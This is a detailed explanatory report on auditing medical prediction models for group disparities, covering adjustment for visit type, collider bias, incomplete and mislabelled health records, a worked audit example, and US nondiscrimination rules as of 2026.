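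Visit type is not clearly allowable or non-allowable by these criteria. A cardiology visit for a heart condition reflects need, while an emergency visit for a repeat prescription probably reflects poor access. An auditor who knows the reason for each visit could treat the two differently, but the label "emergency department" covers visits of both kinds.

In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed that, under certain conditions, the racial gap that remains after adjustment for socioeconomic position is the inequality that would persist if the groups' socioeconomic positions became equal. Researchers often call this gap the effect of race, which is a stronger claim, because nobody can intervene on race as they could on a treatment.

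The within-stratum gap in an audit can be read as the gap that would persist if both groups had the same mix of visits. This holds only if no unmeasured factor affects both visit type and error. For example, if the model makes more errors on severely ill patients wherever they go, sending them to a clinic instead of the emergency department would not prevent all the errors that the calculation attributes to the emergency department.

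### Emergency surgery: from patients to hospitals

The choice of variables to adjust for can change both the size and the direction of a disparity. *Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2022) covers 133,174 Black and 556,331 White patients admitted with conditions such as a burst appendix to 432 hospitals in New York, Florida and Pennsylvania in 2012–13. About 60% of the patients had an operation. The researchers counted a death, a complication or a prolonged stay as an adverse event, and weighted White patients to resemble Black patients on progressively more characteristics. Positive numbers in the table mean worse results for Black patients.

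| Adjusted for | Gap in adverse events, points (95% interval) | Gap in length of stay, days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.1 (−2.4 to −1.8) | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
| Age and sex | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.3) | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.68) |
| All recorded patient characteristics | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) | 0.47 (0.43 to 0.51) |
| Patient characteristics and hospital | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) |

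Black patients seemed to do better in the unadjusted comparison because they were younger. Compared with White patients of the same age and sex, their adverse event rate was 1.7 percentage points higher, or roughly 2,300 additional events among the Black patients in the data. Comparing patients within the same hospital removed most of this gap.

Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that differences between hospitals, including in quality, were an important source of the disparity, and that improving hospitals might reduce it. They did not conclude that Black patients were treated equally. Using Jackson's criteria, they classed both hospital and insurance as non-allowable. Hospital plays the same role here as visit type does in an audit, and adjusting for it helped identify where the disparity came from.

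The evidence is stronger for length of stay than for adverse events. The intervals for length of stay before and after adjustment for hospital don't overlap. For adverse events, the interval after adjustment reaches 1.1 points, which was the estimate before adjustment. The gap in adverse events also depends on the method, and was 2.5 points when the researchers matched patients within hospitals instead of weighting them. They attribute this to poor matching, which removed only 20% of the differences in patients' characteristics within hospitals, while weighting removed 60%. Their explanation is plausible, but weighting still left 40% of those differences, and the hospitals may also have admitted different kinds of patients in ways the data don't record.

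The same study shows that an unequal decision need not cause an unequal outcome. The odds of having an operation were 17% lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same recorded characteristics. Yet the researchers estimated, using Jackson's method, that giving similar patients the same odds of surgery would hardly change the gap in adverse events.

### A children's emergency department: decisions before admission

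In the surgery study, a patient's hospital gave little information about how that patient was treated. But some variables that auditors adjust for are judgments by staff, such as triage acuity, the urgency score that a nurse gives a patient on arrival. Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, analysed 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston between 2019 and 2024. They used propensity scores to match visits by children of different racial groups and calculated odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means that the event was less likely than for White children.

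| | Black / White | Hispanic / White |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, unadjusted | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Admission, adjusted for the child's background and history | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Admission, also adjusted for the visit, including triage score | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Rated "emergent", the second most urgent score | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Admission among children rated emergent | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The third row matches children on complaint, vital signs, diagnoses and urgency, but the urgency score may itself reflect unequal treatment. The fourth row shows that scores differed between groups even for children who matched on what the nurse was likely to know. If nurses rate some Black children as less urgent than equally ill White children, matching on the score treats that decision as a fact about the child's illness, and the adjusted figure of 0.77 would understate the disparity. The second row has the same problem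 at an earlier stage, since the child's background includes insurance and neighbourhood deprivation.

Matching also changed which children were in the comparison. Full adjustment kept 24,867 of the 50,853 visits by Black children and about a third of the visits by Hispanic children. It dropped the rest because they had no close match among visits by White children. Dropping those visits may account for some of the change from 0.44 to 0.77.

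Coggan and colleagues suspect subconscious bias, partly because the gaps were wider among children with normal vital signs, for whom staff have more discretion. The data fit this explanation, but they could also fit differences in illness that a nurse could see and that weren't recorded. A lower admission rate also doesn't always mean worse care, since some of the White children may not have needed admission.

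The researchers also trained a model to predict admission from these records. Triage score was among its most important inputs, and it affected predictions more for Black children than for White children. An audit that compared the model's errors within each triage score would use the nurses' decisions twice, once as an input to the model and once to decide which patients count as similar.

### Adjusting to find the fault, or leaving the harm visible

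People who favour adjusting for visit type want to know what to fix, and a pooled gap alone gives developers and health systems little guidance. A developer can retrain a model but can't open clinics or extend insurance. If the gap disappears within visit types, the developer should look at why the model does badly on certain visits, and the health system should look at why one group has so many of those visits.

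One argument against adjustment is that a missed diagnosis harms the patient whatever its cause. An organisation that reports only the adjusted gap can present unequal access as a harmless difference in case mix, leaving no apparent reason to act on it. Adjustment will also remove more of the gap in health systems that segregate their patients more thoroughly.

Both arguments are sound, but neither justifies always adjusting for every variable or for none. Making no adjustment would have hidden the harm in the surgery study, where the raw figures favoured Black patients only because they were younger. In Boston, the unequal triage scores would have been hidden by adjusting for everything recorded. The disagreement is over which variables to adjust for, and better statistics won't settle it because it is partly a moral question.

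Reporting the pooled gap alongside the gap within visit types addresses much of each concern. In the hypothetical emergency department example, the pooled gap is 4.5 points, so B's patients bear more of the errors. The gap within visit types is zero, so the model does equally well for both groups in the same kind of visit. If the records measure illness well enough, the auditor can also report the 3.0-point gap that remains after adjusting for severity alone, which separates the effect of greater need from that of unequal access.

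Someone could still object that even the 1.5 points attributed to severity are part of the disparity, because B's patients may be more severely ill after going without care for years. Readers who take this view can use the pooled figure, which includes those points. But reporting both figures doesn't settle which one a hospital should use when it has to accept or reject the model on a single number.

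## What a comparison within visits cannot show

The pooled gap and the gap within visit types both come from visits that took place and what clinicians recorded about them. Both can mislead if some patients never got a visit, if one group's records are less complete, or if the recorded diagnoses are wrong. An auditor needs outside data to find any of these problems.

### Patients who never reach the clinic

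Suppose groups A and B each include 1,000 people with a heart condition, 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill. A model that reads cardiology records misses 10% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones in both groups. Everyone in group A sees a cardiologist. In group B, all of the severely ill people do, but only a quarter of the mildly ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases seen in cardiology | 500 | 500 |
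| Mild cases seen in cardiology | 500 | 125 |
| Cases the model misses | 50 + 100 = 150 | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| Miss rate within cardiology | 15% | 12% |
| Cases that never reach cardiology | 0 | 375 |

The model works equally well for equally ill patients, but B looks better served in a comparison within cardiology. That comparison leaves out 375 of B's patients, who had no cardiology visit. If the audit counted them as missed, B's miss rate would be 45%.

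This kind of selection bias is called collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others affect. Here, group and severity both affect whether a patient reaches cardiology. Group and severity are unrelated in the population, but within the clinic 80% of group B's patients are severely ill, compared with 50% of group A's. In Simpson's pack of cards, the collider is whether a card is dirty.

The bias can also go in the other direction. If the model missed 20% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones for both A and B, the miss rate within cardiology would be 15% for A and 18% for B. Selection can also hide a real fault. Suppose the model missed 13% of B's severe cases and 23% of B's mild ones, 3 points more than for A at each severity level. B's miss rate within cardiology would then be 15%, the same as A's.

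*Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) shows how large such distortions can be. In its invented data on 10,000 patients, gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. But among the 1,427 patients who attend a rheumatology clinic, those with gout are only 0.11 times as likely as the others to have rheumatoid arthritis. Either disease is a reason to attend, so a patient there who doesn't have gout probably has rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers can cause the same problem without choosing a clinic if they include gout patients only when a joint fluid test confirmed the diagnosis. Rheumatologists do this test more often than primary care doctors, so the patients included are mostly people who saw a rheumatologist. An audit that required a heart scan could select cardiology patients in the same way.

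Weiskopf and colleagues warn that later adjustment can't repair a study if both of the variables it compares affect who gets into the data. Adjustment could work in the cardiology example, because severity affects who gets in and the model's error does not. An auditor with a reliable measure of severity could compare cases of the same severity and would correctly find no gap, but the data would still be missing the 375 absent patients.

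Access to cardiology differs between groups in the United States. The *Heart Failure Admission Service Triage (H-FAST) Study* found that Black and Latinx patients with heart failure at one large teaching hospital were disproportionately admitted to general medicine instead of cardiology. The strongest predictor of admission to cardiology was already having a cardiologist in the hospital's network. *Relationship Between Hospital Team Segregation Index, Heart Failure, and Ischemic Heart Disease* found that Black patients with heart failure had less access to cardiology care even among people with commercial insurance or Medicare. Whether this would bias an audit depends on which patients are left out. If admission to cardiology depends on already having a cardiologist and hardly at all on severity, the patients admitted there may be no sicker than the rest, and the bias in the miss rate would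 be small.

Predicted risks can apply more reliably than miss rates to people outside the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a model makes the best possible use of patients' features and group, its predicted risks stay correct for these people as long as entry into the data depends only on features or only on group. This is no longer guaranteed if entry also depends on the outcome, as in the earlier example of data limited to confirmed diagnoses.

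To find the absent patients, an auditor needs a source that covers people whether or not they got the visit. Population surveys can show how many people went without care. *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care* (2026) cites American surveys in which 33% to 38% of people had delayed or avoided care. Linked insurance claims or primary care records can identify people who have a heart diagnosis but never saw a cardiologist, although claims leave out the uninsured.

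Suppose linked records show that a mildly ill patient in group B has a one in four chance of reaching cardiology. The auditor can then count each of the 125 mild cases four times, which gives a miss rate of (50 + 100) / 1,000 = 15%, the same as A's. This assumes that the mildly ill patients who reached cardiology resemble those who didn't. Weiskopf and colleagues also suggest drawing patients from primary care, where entry depends less on any one disease, and repeating an analysis with different kinds of care to see whether the result changes.

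### Patients whose records are less complete

Two patients in the same clinic can have records of very different quality. Someone who puts off appointments or attends several unconnected clinics will have fewer diagnoses on file at each clinic. The model then has less information, and the auditor's adjustments can also go wrong. Suppose a patient in group B has four chronic conditions but only two are recorded. An auditor who matches on recorded diagnoses may pair this patient with someone from group A who has only two conditions, and so treat them as equally sick when the patient from group B is sicker.

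The most direct evidence comes from *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024). *Nature Health* published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint. The study used data on 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme that combines surveys with health records. In the survey, 42.9% of participants said they had had trouble affording care in the past year (cost-constrained care) and 34.6% said they had delayed it (delayed care), with many reporting both. The other 46.4% had "standard care". By group, 49.8% of White, 39.4% of Black and 32.5% of Hispanic participants had standard care.

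The researchers then checked whether 37 conditions that participants reported also appeared in their health records. For 29 of them, the condition was missing significantly more often for people with cost-constrained or delayed care. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with less access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

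These differences are consistent but small compared with the number of diagnoses missing for everyone. In a regression that controlled for the condition, less access lowered the chance of a diagnosis being on record by only about 1 percentage point, or 2 points in the previous year's records alone. Some of the "missing" diagnoses are probably in another hospital's files, because All of Us receives records only from participating organisations. Everyone in the study had a health record, so the study can show little about people who get no care at all.

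Zink and colleagues also trained a model to predict who would have a new record of type 2 diabetes within two years. The case counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23,705 | 22,822 | 18,626 |
| Average age | 58.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| New diabetes on record | 0.6% (about 140) | 0.7% (about 160) | 0.7% (about 130) |
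| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |

AUC did not differ significantly between the groups. The published intervals for sensitivity, which extend less than 1 point either way, are far too narrow. With about 140 cases, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 8 points. With that margin, the largest gap in sensitivity, 9.4 points, is about 1.6 standard errors, so the study doesn't firmly establish that sensitivity differs.

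People with less access were 8 to 13 years younger, but new diabetes was at least as common among them. This rules out lower risk, which usually reduces sensitivity at a shared threshold, as the explanation for the gap. The model either underestimated their risk or was worse at telling high-risk people from low-risk people. Incomplete records could cause both problems, but the gap might also have nothing to do with records.

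The best evidence that records matter is that the model improved when the researchers gave it the conditions that participants had reported themselves. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between groups shrank greatly or disappeared. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, also rose, so the model was not simply marking more people positive. AUC rose too, but not significantly. Adding only whether a person had standard care helped much less.

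Getzen and Long deleted information from real records to imitate different levels of access. They removed related items together, such as a diabetes diagnosis and an insulin prescription, because real records tend to contain both or neither. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, they said that the missing data worsened predictions of high blood pressure and diabetes more for Black patients than for White patients. A simulation like this can show that missing records cause errors, but the size of the effect depends on how much the researchers choose to delete.

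An auditor can look for incomplete records by asking a sample of patients about their conditions, or by linking their records to insurance claims and other hospitals' files. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (2026) uses claims in this way. Each source also has gaps. Patients under-report some conditions, and in All of Us, drug use disorder and aortic aneurysm appeared more often in the records than in the survey. Claims include care received elsewhere but not undiagnosed illnesses.

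### Patients whose illness nobody recorded

Zink and colleagues' model predicted a recorded diagnosis, and the researchers could not check how accurate those records were. A person with undiagnosed diabetes counts as not having it, so a prediction of no diabetes is scored as correct. If this happens more often in one group, the model can look fair in every visit type and still miss far more cases in that group.

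Suppose a clinic has two groups of patients, A and B, and 100 patients in each have a condition. Doctors record it for all 100 in A but only 70 in B. A model trained on these records finds 80% of the recorded cases and none of the unrecorded ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 70 |
| Cases the model finds | 80 | 56 |
| Miss rate according to the records | 20% | 20% |
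| True miss rate | 20% | 44% |

Dividing the visits more finely wouldn't help if doctors under-recorded B's illness in every type of visit. If a better model found some of the unrecorded cases, the audit would count them as false alarms, as with annotation shift in chest X-rays.

#### Cost as a stand-in for need

The classic case is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, the 2019 paper in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited the extra-care software. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use race, and its risk score predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year.

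| Patients with similar risk scores | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual costs, median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Actual costs, top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The software was well calibrated to costs for both Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs within each visit type could easily have found good agreement in every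 one.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised Black patients' share of the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining on a different outcome had a smaller effect, with Black patients making up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when a new model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The number of conditions also depends on diagnosis, so it may still understate illness in people who see doctors less.

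An auditor may not need much data to choose between possible outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined this case with a method called AEquity. With 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, AEquity identified which of three outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) produced the least bias. The method can't help if every available outcome understates one group's illness.

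#### What blood tests on everyone reveal

Undiagnosed disease is hard to measure because doctors test only some patients. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from every participant when they joined. They compared the blood results with the health records of 186,449 people. They also trained models to predict either recorded diagnoses or the blood results, and used them to choose which people without a diagnosis to test.

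| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood result in the disease range but nothing on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of these, on record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For diabetes, the shortfall came entirely from non-white participants. The model trained on records found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. But the records model chose 26% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and the blood-results model chose 74%, so it found nearly three times as many cases by testing nearly three times as many people. Part of the difference may come from the blood test, because South Asian and Black people can have higher results at the same blood sugar level.

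Under-recording of illness can be worse in more advantaged groups. Among people with blood results in the anaemia range, 57% of non-white and 36% of white participants already had anaemia on record, as did 45% of the most deprived fifth and 34% of the least deprived. Recording after the blood test was also faster in the non-white and most deprived groups, and severity did not explain the difference. An auditor who assumed that doctors always under-record illness in disadvantaged groups would have corrected the anaemia figures in the wrong direction.

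The choice of outcome can also change which model looks best. Of four anaemia models, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying people who had anaemia-range blood results at the start. An audit that used later diagnoses as the truth would have ranked that model first.

However, a single blood result doesn't establish a diagnosis, and some doctors may have reasonably decided that a borderline value didn't need one. When researchers retested people who had anaemia-range results but no recorded diagnosis, only 26% were still in that range. But when Jeong and colleagues counted only more extreme values, the shortfall grew to 32% for diabetes and 48% for anaemia, so borderline results don't explain it.

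#### When a model learns the error

Wrong labels for one group do more harm when the model can detect group membership. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. When group membership was hard to detect from the images, accuracy for the affected group mostly recovered, because the model learned from the other group what the disease looks like. The easier membership was to detect, the more accuracy fell for the affected group, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Visit records often contain strong clues to group membership, such as an interpreter's presence or a home address, so a model that uses them could learn to repeat doctors' omissions for the affected group.

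Some methods look for wrong labels without outside data by training a second model and checking where it disagrees with the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested one such method on medical images. The method detected moderate errors concentrated in one group, but the signal weakened when the errors were complete. The second model can learn a systematic error as if it were correct, so these methods can flag possible errors but can't show that the labels are right.

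Chart review, in which clinicians read the full notes and decide whether the patient had the condition, is a stronger check because it can find illnesses that a doctor described but never entered as a diagnosis. But it is slow, and *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports that labelling a single medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes. The paper proposes combining a small set of expert labels with the many unlabelled records, which makes estimates of the gap between groups more precise without extra labelling.

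Chart review can't find an illness that no one looked for. To find it, an auditor needs results from a test given regardless of symptoms, as in UK Biobank or a screening programme. Many people must be tested because unrecorded illness is rare in most groups. In UK Biobank, 2.6% of non-white and 0.7% of white participants without a diabetes record had a result in the diabetes range. At those rates, an auditor would have to test about 1,150 non-white and 4,300 white people to find 30 cases in each group, which would still give only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

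## Reporting the result and deciding what to repair

An auditor who publishes a single number, pooled or adjusted, leaves readers unable to tell what went wrong. A minimum report contains six things:

- the pooled gap
- the gap in each visit type, with its interval and the number of cases
- the standardised gap and the reference mix behind it
- the mix component
- any visit types without overlap
- the reason for treating visit type as something to adjust for, or not

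### A completed report

Suppose a hospital network uses a model that reads visit records and flags harmful drug reactions. Patients in group A prefer to speak English, and those in group B prefer another language. Pharmacists read a random sample of records without seeing the model's output and found 3,100 reactions. The auditor chose the visit types and the reference mix before calculating any results.

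| Visit type | A: missed / cases | B: missed / cases | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 120 / 1,200 (10%) | 36 / 300 (12%) | 2 (−2 to 6) |
| Emergency | 90 / 300 (30%) | 192 / 600 (32%) | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Psychiatry | 80 / 500 (16%) | 30 / 100 (30%) | 14 (4 to 24) |
| Refugee health clinic | No cases | 17 / 100 (17%) | No comparison |
| All visits | 290 / 2,000 (14.5%) | 275 / 1,100 (25.0%) | 10.5 (7.5 to 13.5) |

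The rest of the report fits in a second table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Visit types without overlap | Refugee health clinic, with 9% of B's cases and none of A's |
| Gap over the three shared visit types | 11.3 points |
| Standardised gap, using B's mix (30% primary care, 60% emergency, 10% psychiatry) | 3.2 points (−0.9 to 7.3) |
| Mix component, using A's miss rates | 8.1 points |
| The same two figures using A's mix and B's miss rates | 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.5) and 6.3 points |
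| Is visit type adjustable? | Only for locating faults. In a survey, 40% of B's emergency patients had first tried to book a clinic appointment, compared with 15% of A's. |

The standardised gap and the mix component add up to 11.3 points, not 10.5, because they leave out the refugee clinic. The model misses fewer of B's cases there than elsewhere, so the gap is wider without it.

The psychiatry gap is 14 points. Chance alone would produce one that large only about 0.4% of the time, which is still convincing after correction for three tests. Psychiatry adds 1.4 points to the standardised gap because it accounts for only a tenth of B's cases in the shared visit types. If the auditor published only the standardised gap of 3.2 points, whose interval includes zero, the model might look fair.

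The results for primary care and emergency visits are inconclusive. Both intervals extend beyond the equivalence margin of 5 points, so they do not show that the model works equally well for the two groups.

The survey suggests that poor access causes some of B's emergency visits, but it doesn't show that it causes all of them, so the auditor shouldn't attribute the whole mix component to unequal access.

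### Reading the pattern

Most results resemble one of five patterns, or a combination of them.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap vanishes within visit types | The groups' different visits produce the gap | Why the visits differ, and whether the model could do better on the hard ones | Retrain on more of the hard visits; ask patients how they came to have them |
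| The gap persists in every visit type | Visit mix is not the main cause | Severity, incomplete records or a fault in the model | Compare patients of similar severity; compare actual sensitivity with the value expected from the predicted risks |
| The gap sits in one specialty | Something about that specialty affects one group more | Chance, or the habits of a few clinicians | Test new cases; read the records of missed cases |
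| The gap reverses within visit types | Visit mix more than accounts for the pooled gap | Whether the group that now looks better served has easier cases in each visit type | Compare severity within each visit type |
| Equal pooled rates mask a gap | A favourable visit mix offsets worse performance | The same causes as for a persistent gap | The same checks as for a persistent gap |

A gap has vanished only if its interval lies within the equivalence margin.

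The drug reaction audit combines the first and third patterns. Visit mix accounts for most of the pooled gap, but there is also a gap within psychiatry. The auditor should investigate the visit mix and the psychiatry gap separately.

Ladhania and colleagues suggest several explanations for gaps that persist after matching. The data may lack income or insurance, which affect access to care. The model may rely on proxies for race that don't work equally well in every group, or clinicians may have documented the outcome differently. They also suggest checking for unequal access by comparing the patients who received care with everyone who was eligible for it.

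### Why a gap due to visit mix still needs action

Missed drug reactions in the emergency department harm B's patients whatever the cause of the gap, so the network should want to prevent them whether or not it favors adjusting for visit type. The table shows the estimated effects of three possible changes in the invented audit.

| Change | Fewer misses in B | Fewer misses in A | Pooled gap afterwards |
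|---|---|---|---|
| B's miss rate in psychiatry falls to A's | 14 | 0 | 9.2 points |
| The emergency miss rate falls by 10 points for both groups | 60 | 30 | 6.5 points |
| B's cases in the shared visit types have the same mix as A's | 63 | 0 | 4.8 points |

The psychiatry gap is the clearest sign of unequal performance, but closing it would prevent the fewest misses. Although the audit found no clear gap in the emergency department, improving the model there would help B's patients four times as much and would also help A's patients.

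The third estimate is the least certain because it assumes that B's emergency department cases would be as easy to detect as its other cases if the patients went to a clinic instead. If emergency patients are harder to assess because they are sicker, moving them would prevent fewer misses than estimated.

### Matching the repair to the cause

#### Changing the model

More training data is the natural remedy if the model was trained on too few emergency records. It can be worthwhile even when the gap within visit types is zero, because a badly trained model can also have no such gap.

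Lowering the threshold for emergency visits is quicker, but it produces more false alarms. Suppose the 900 cases come from 18,000 emergency visits, and doing so raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points but reduces specificity from 95% to 90%. The model would find 90 more reactions and raise 855 more false alarms, about 9.5 for each extra reaction. Pharmacists might accept that if checking each alarm takes a minute, but not if it takes half an hour.

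Recalibration is suitable when the predicted risks for a visit type are consistently too high or too low. It won't help much if the model can't separate emergency patients who have a reaction from those who don't, because simple recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk. In the KAISEN simulations, separate thresholds narrowed the gap far more reliably than recalibration did.

For persistent gaps with a known source, Ladhania and colleagues also list fairness constraints (training rules that penalise unequal performance), checks on individual features, and separate models for each group. They warn that each involves trade-offs with overall performance. Here, 100 cases are far too few to train a separate psychiatry model for group B.

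#### Changing the records

The psychiatry gap might come from the notes. If clinicians write less when they work through an interpreter, the model has less information to use. The network could test this by giving pharmacists only the text that the model reads. If the pharmacists also miss more of B's cases, the remedy is better notes, perhaps with more interpreter time or a standard question about side effects.

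If records are incomplete because patients get care in several places, linking those records to other hospitals' files or asking patients about their conditions may help more than retraining the model.

#### Changing access to care

Some of B's patients went to the emergency department after trying to book a clinic appointment. More appointments with interpreters, easier referral to specialists or better insurance coverage could reduce these visits. A better model cannot replace these changes, because if a patient waits too long for an appointment, a drug may harm them before any software reads their record.

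The network should decide who is responsible for each part of the gap. The developer can work on the emergency miss rate, the psychiatry department on its notes, and the network and insurers on appointments and coverage. The auditor should repeat the full report after any change, because lowering one threshold or opening one clinic can affect both the miss rates and the mix of visits.

### What US law requires

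The main US rule on these tools is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", including AI, and has three parts:

- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
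- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the protected traits.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The first part took effect in July 2024 and the other two in May 2025, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter to healthcare organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025).

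None of the three parts mentions case mix or specifies whether to adjust comparisons between groups. The letter suggests auditing tools in "real world" scenarios but gives no method for comparing groups. An organisation could therefore audit its tools using either the pooled gap or the adjusted one.

In its preamble to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), HHS declined to require any specific remedy and said it would judge each case separately. It may consider an organisation's size and resources, and whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. A completed report like the one above would be useful evidence of such a process.

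The duties to identify tools and reduce risk apply only to tools that use a protected trait directly. They would not cover a model that used visit type and neighbourhood but no protected trait, even if those inputs were proxies for race, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply. This exception may cover few tools, because HHS expects that many use age, which is a protected trait.

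The rule also affects the choice of remedy. A separate threshold for each racial group would make race an input to the decision, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights describes race as a more suspect input than age. A separate threshold for emergency visits would not use race. The office also suggests letting staff override a tool and training them to interpret its output. Both measures could protect emergency patients while the developer works on the model.

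#### The rule's status in late 2026

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the others remain in force.

A change to the regulations under a different civil rights law may still affect enforcement. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until July 2026, HHS's Title VI regulations also prohibited practices that had a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. HHS then removed those provisions, but it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

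LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds partly from Title VI, so HHS may also become less willing to act on a racial gap in a model's errors without evidence of intent. A gap that an auditor attributes to visit mix would probably be an especially weak basis for a case.

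Hospitals may also find it harder to learn how a developer trained a model. Section 92.210 doesn't require them to obtain the training data, and the 2024 preamble relied partly on separate rules requiring developers of certified health software to disclose information about their tools. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that HHS's health technology office has removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven. A hospital should check which disclosures still apply and require any others it needs by contract, such as the number of training records from each visit type.

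### What reporting guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers report performance in key subgroups and any steps they took to make the model fair. The paper defines a fair model as one that does not discriminate by characteristics such as age, race, sex or socioeconomic status. That definition doesn't settle whether a performance gap between groups counts as discrimination if it disappears when visits of the same type are compared.

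According to the guideline's glossary, the data used to evaluate a model should represent the patients the model is meant for. An audit made up mostly of clinic visits therefore provides little evidence about emergency patients. But data can represent the whole population well and still include two groups with very different visits.

TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers should report, while PROBAST+AI, a companion tool published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction model studies. Researchers who use either should still publish their reason for adjusting or not adjusting for visit type, because that reason depends on how patients in their own data came to have those visits.

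Many studies don't yet report basic information about fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* reviewed nine studies against the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. Only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not mention fairness.
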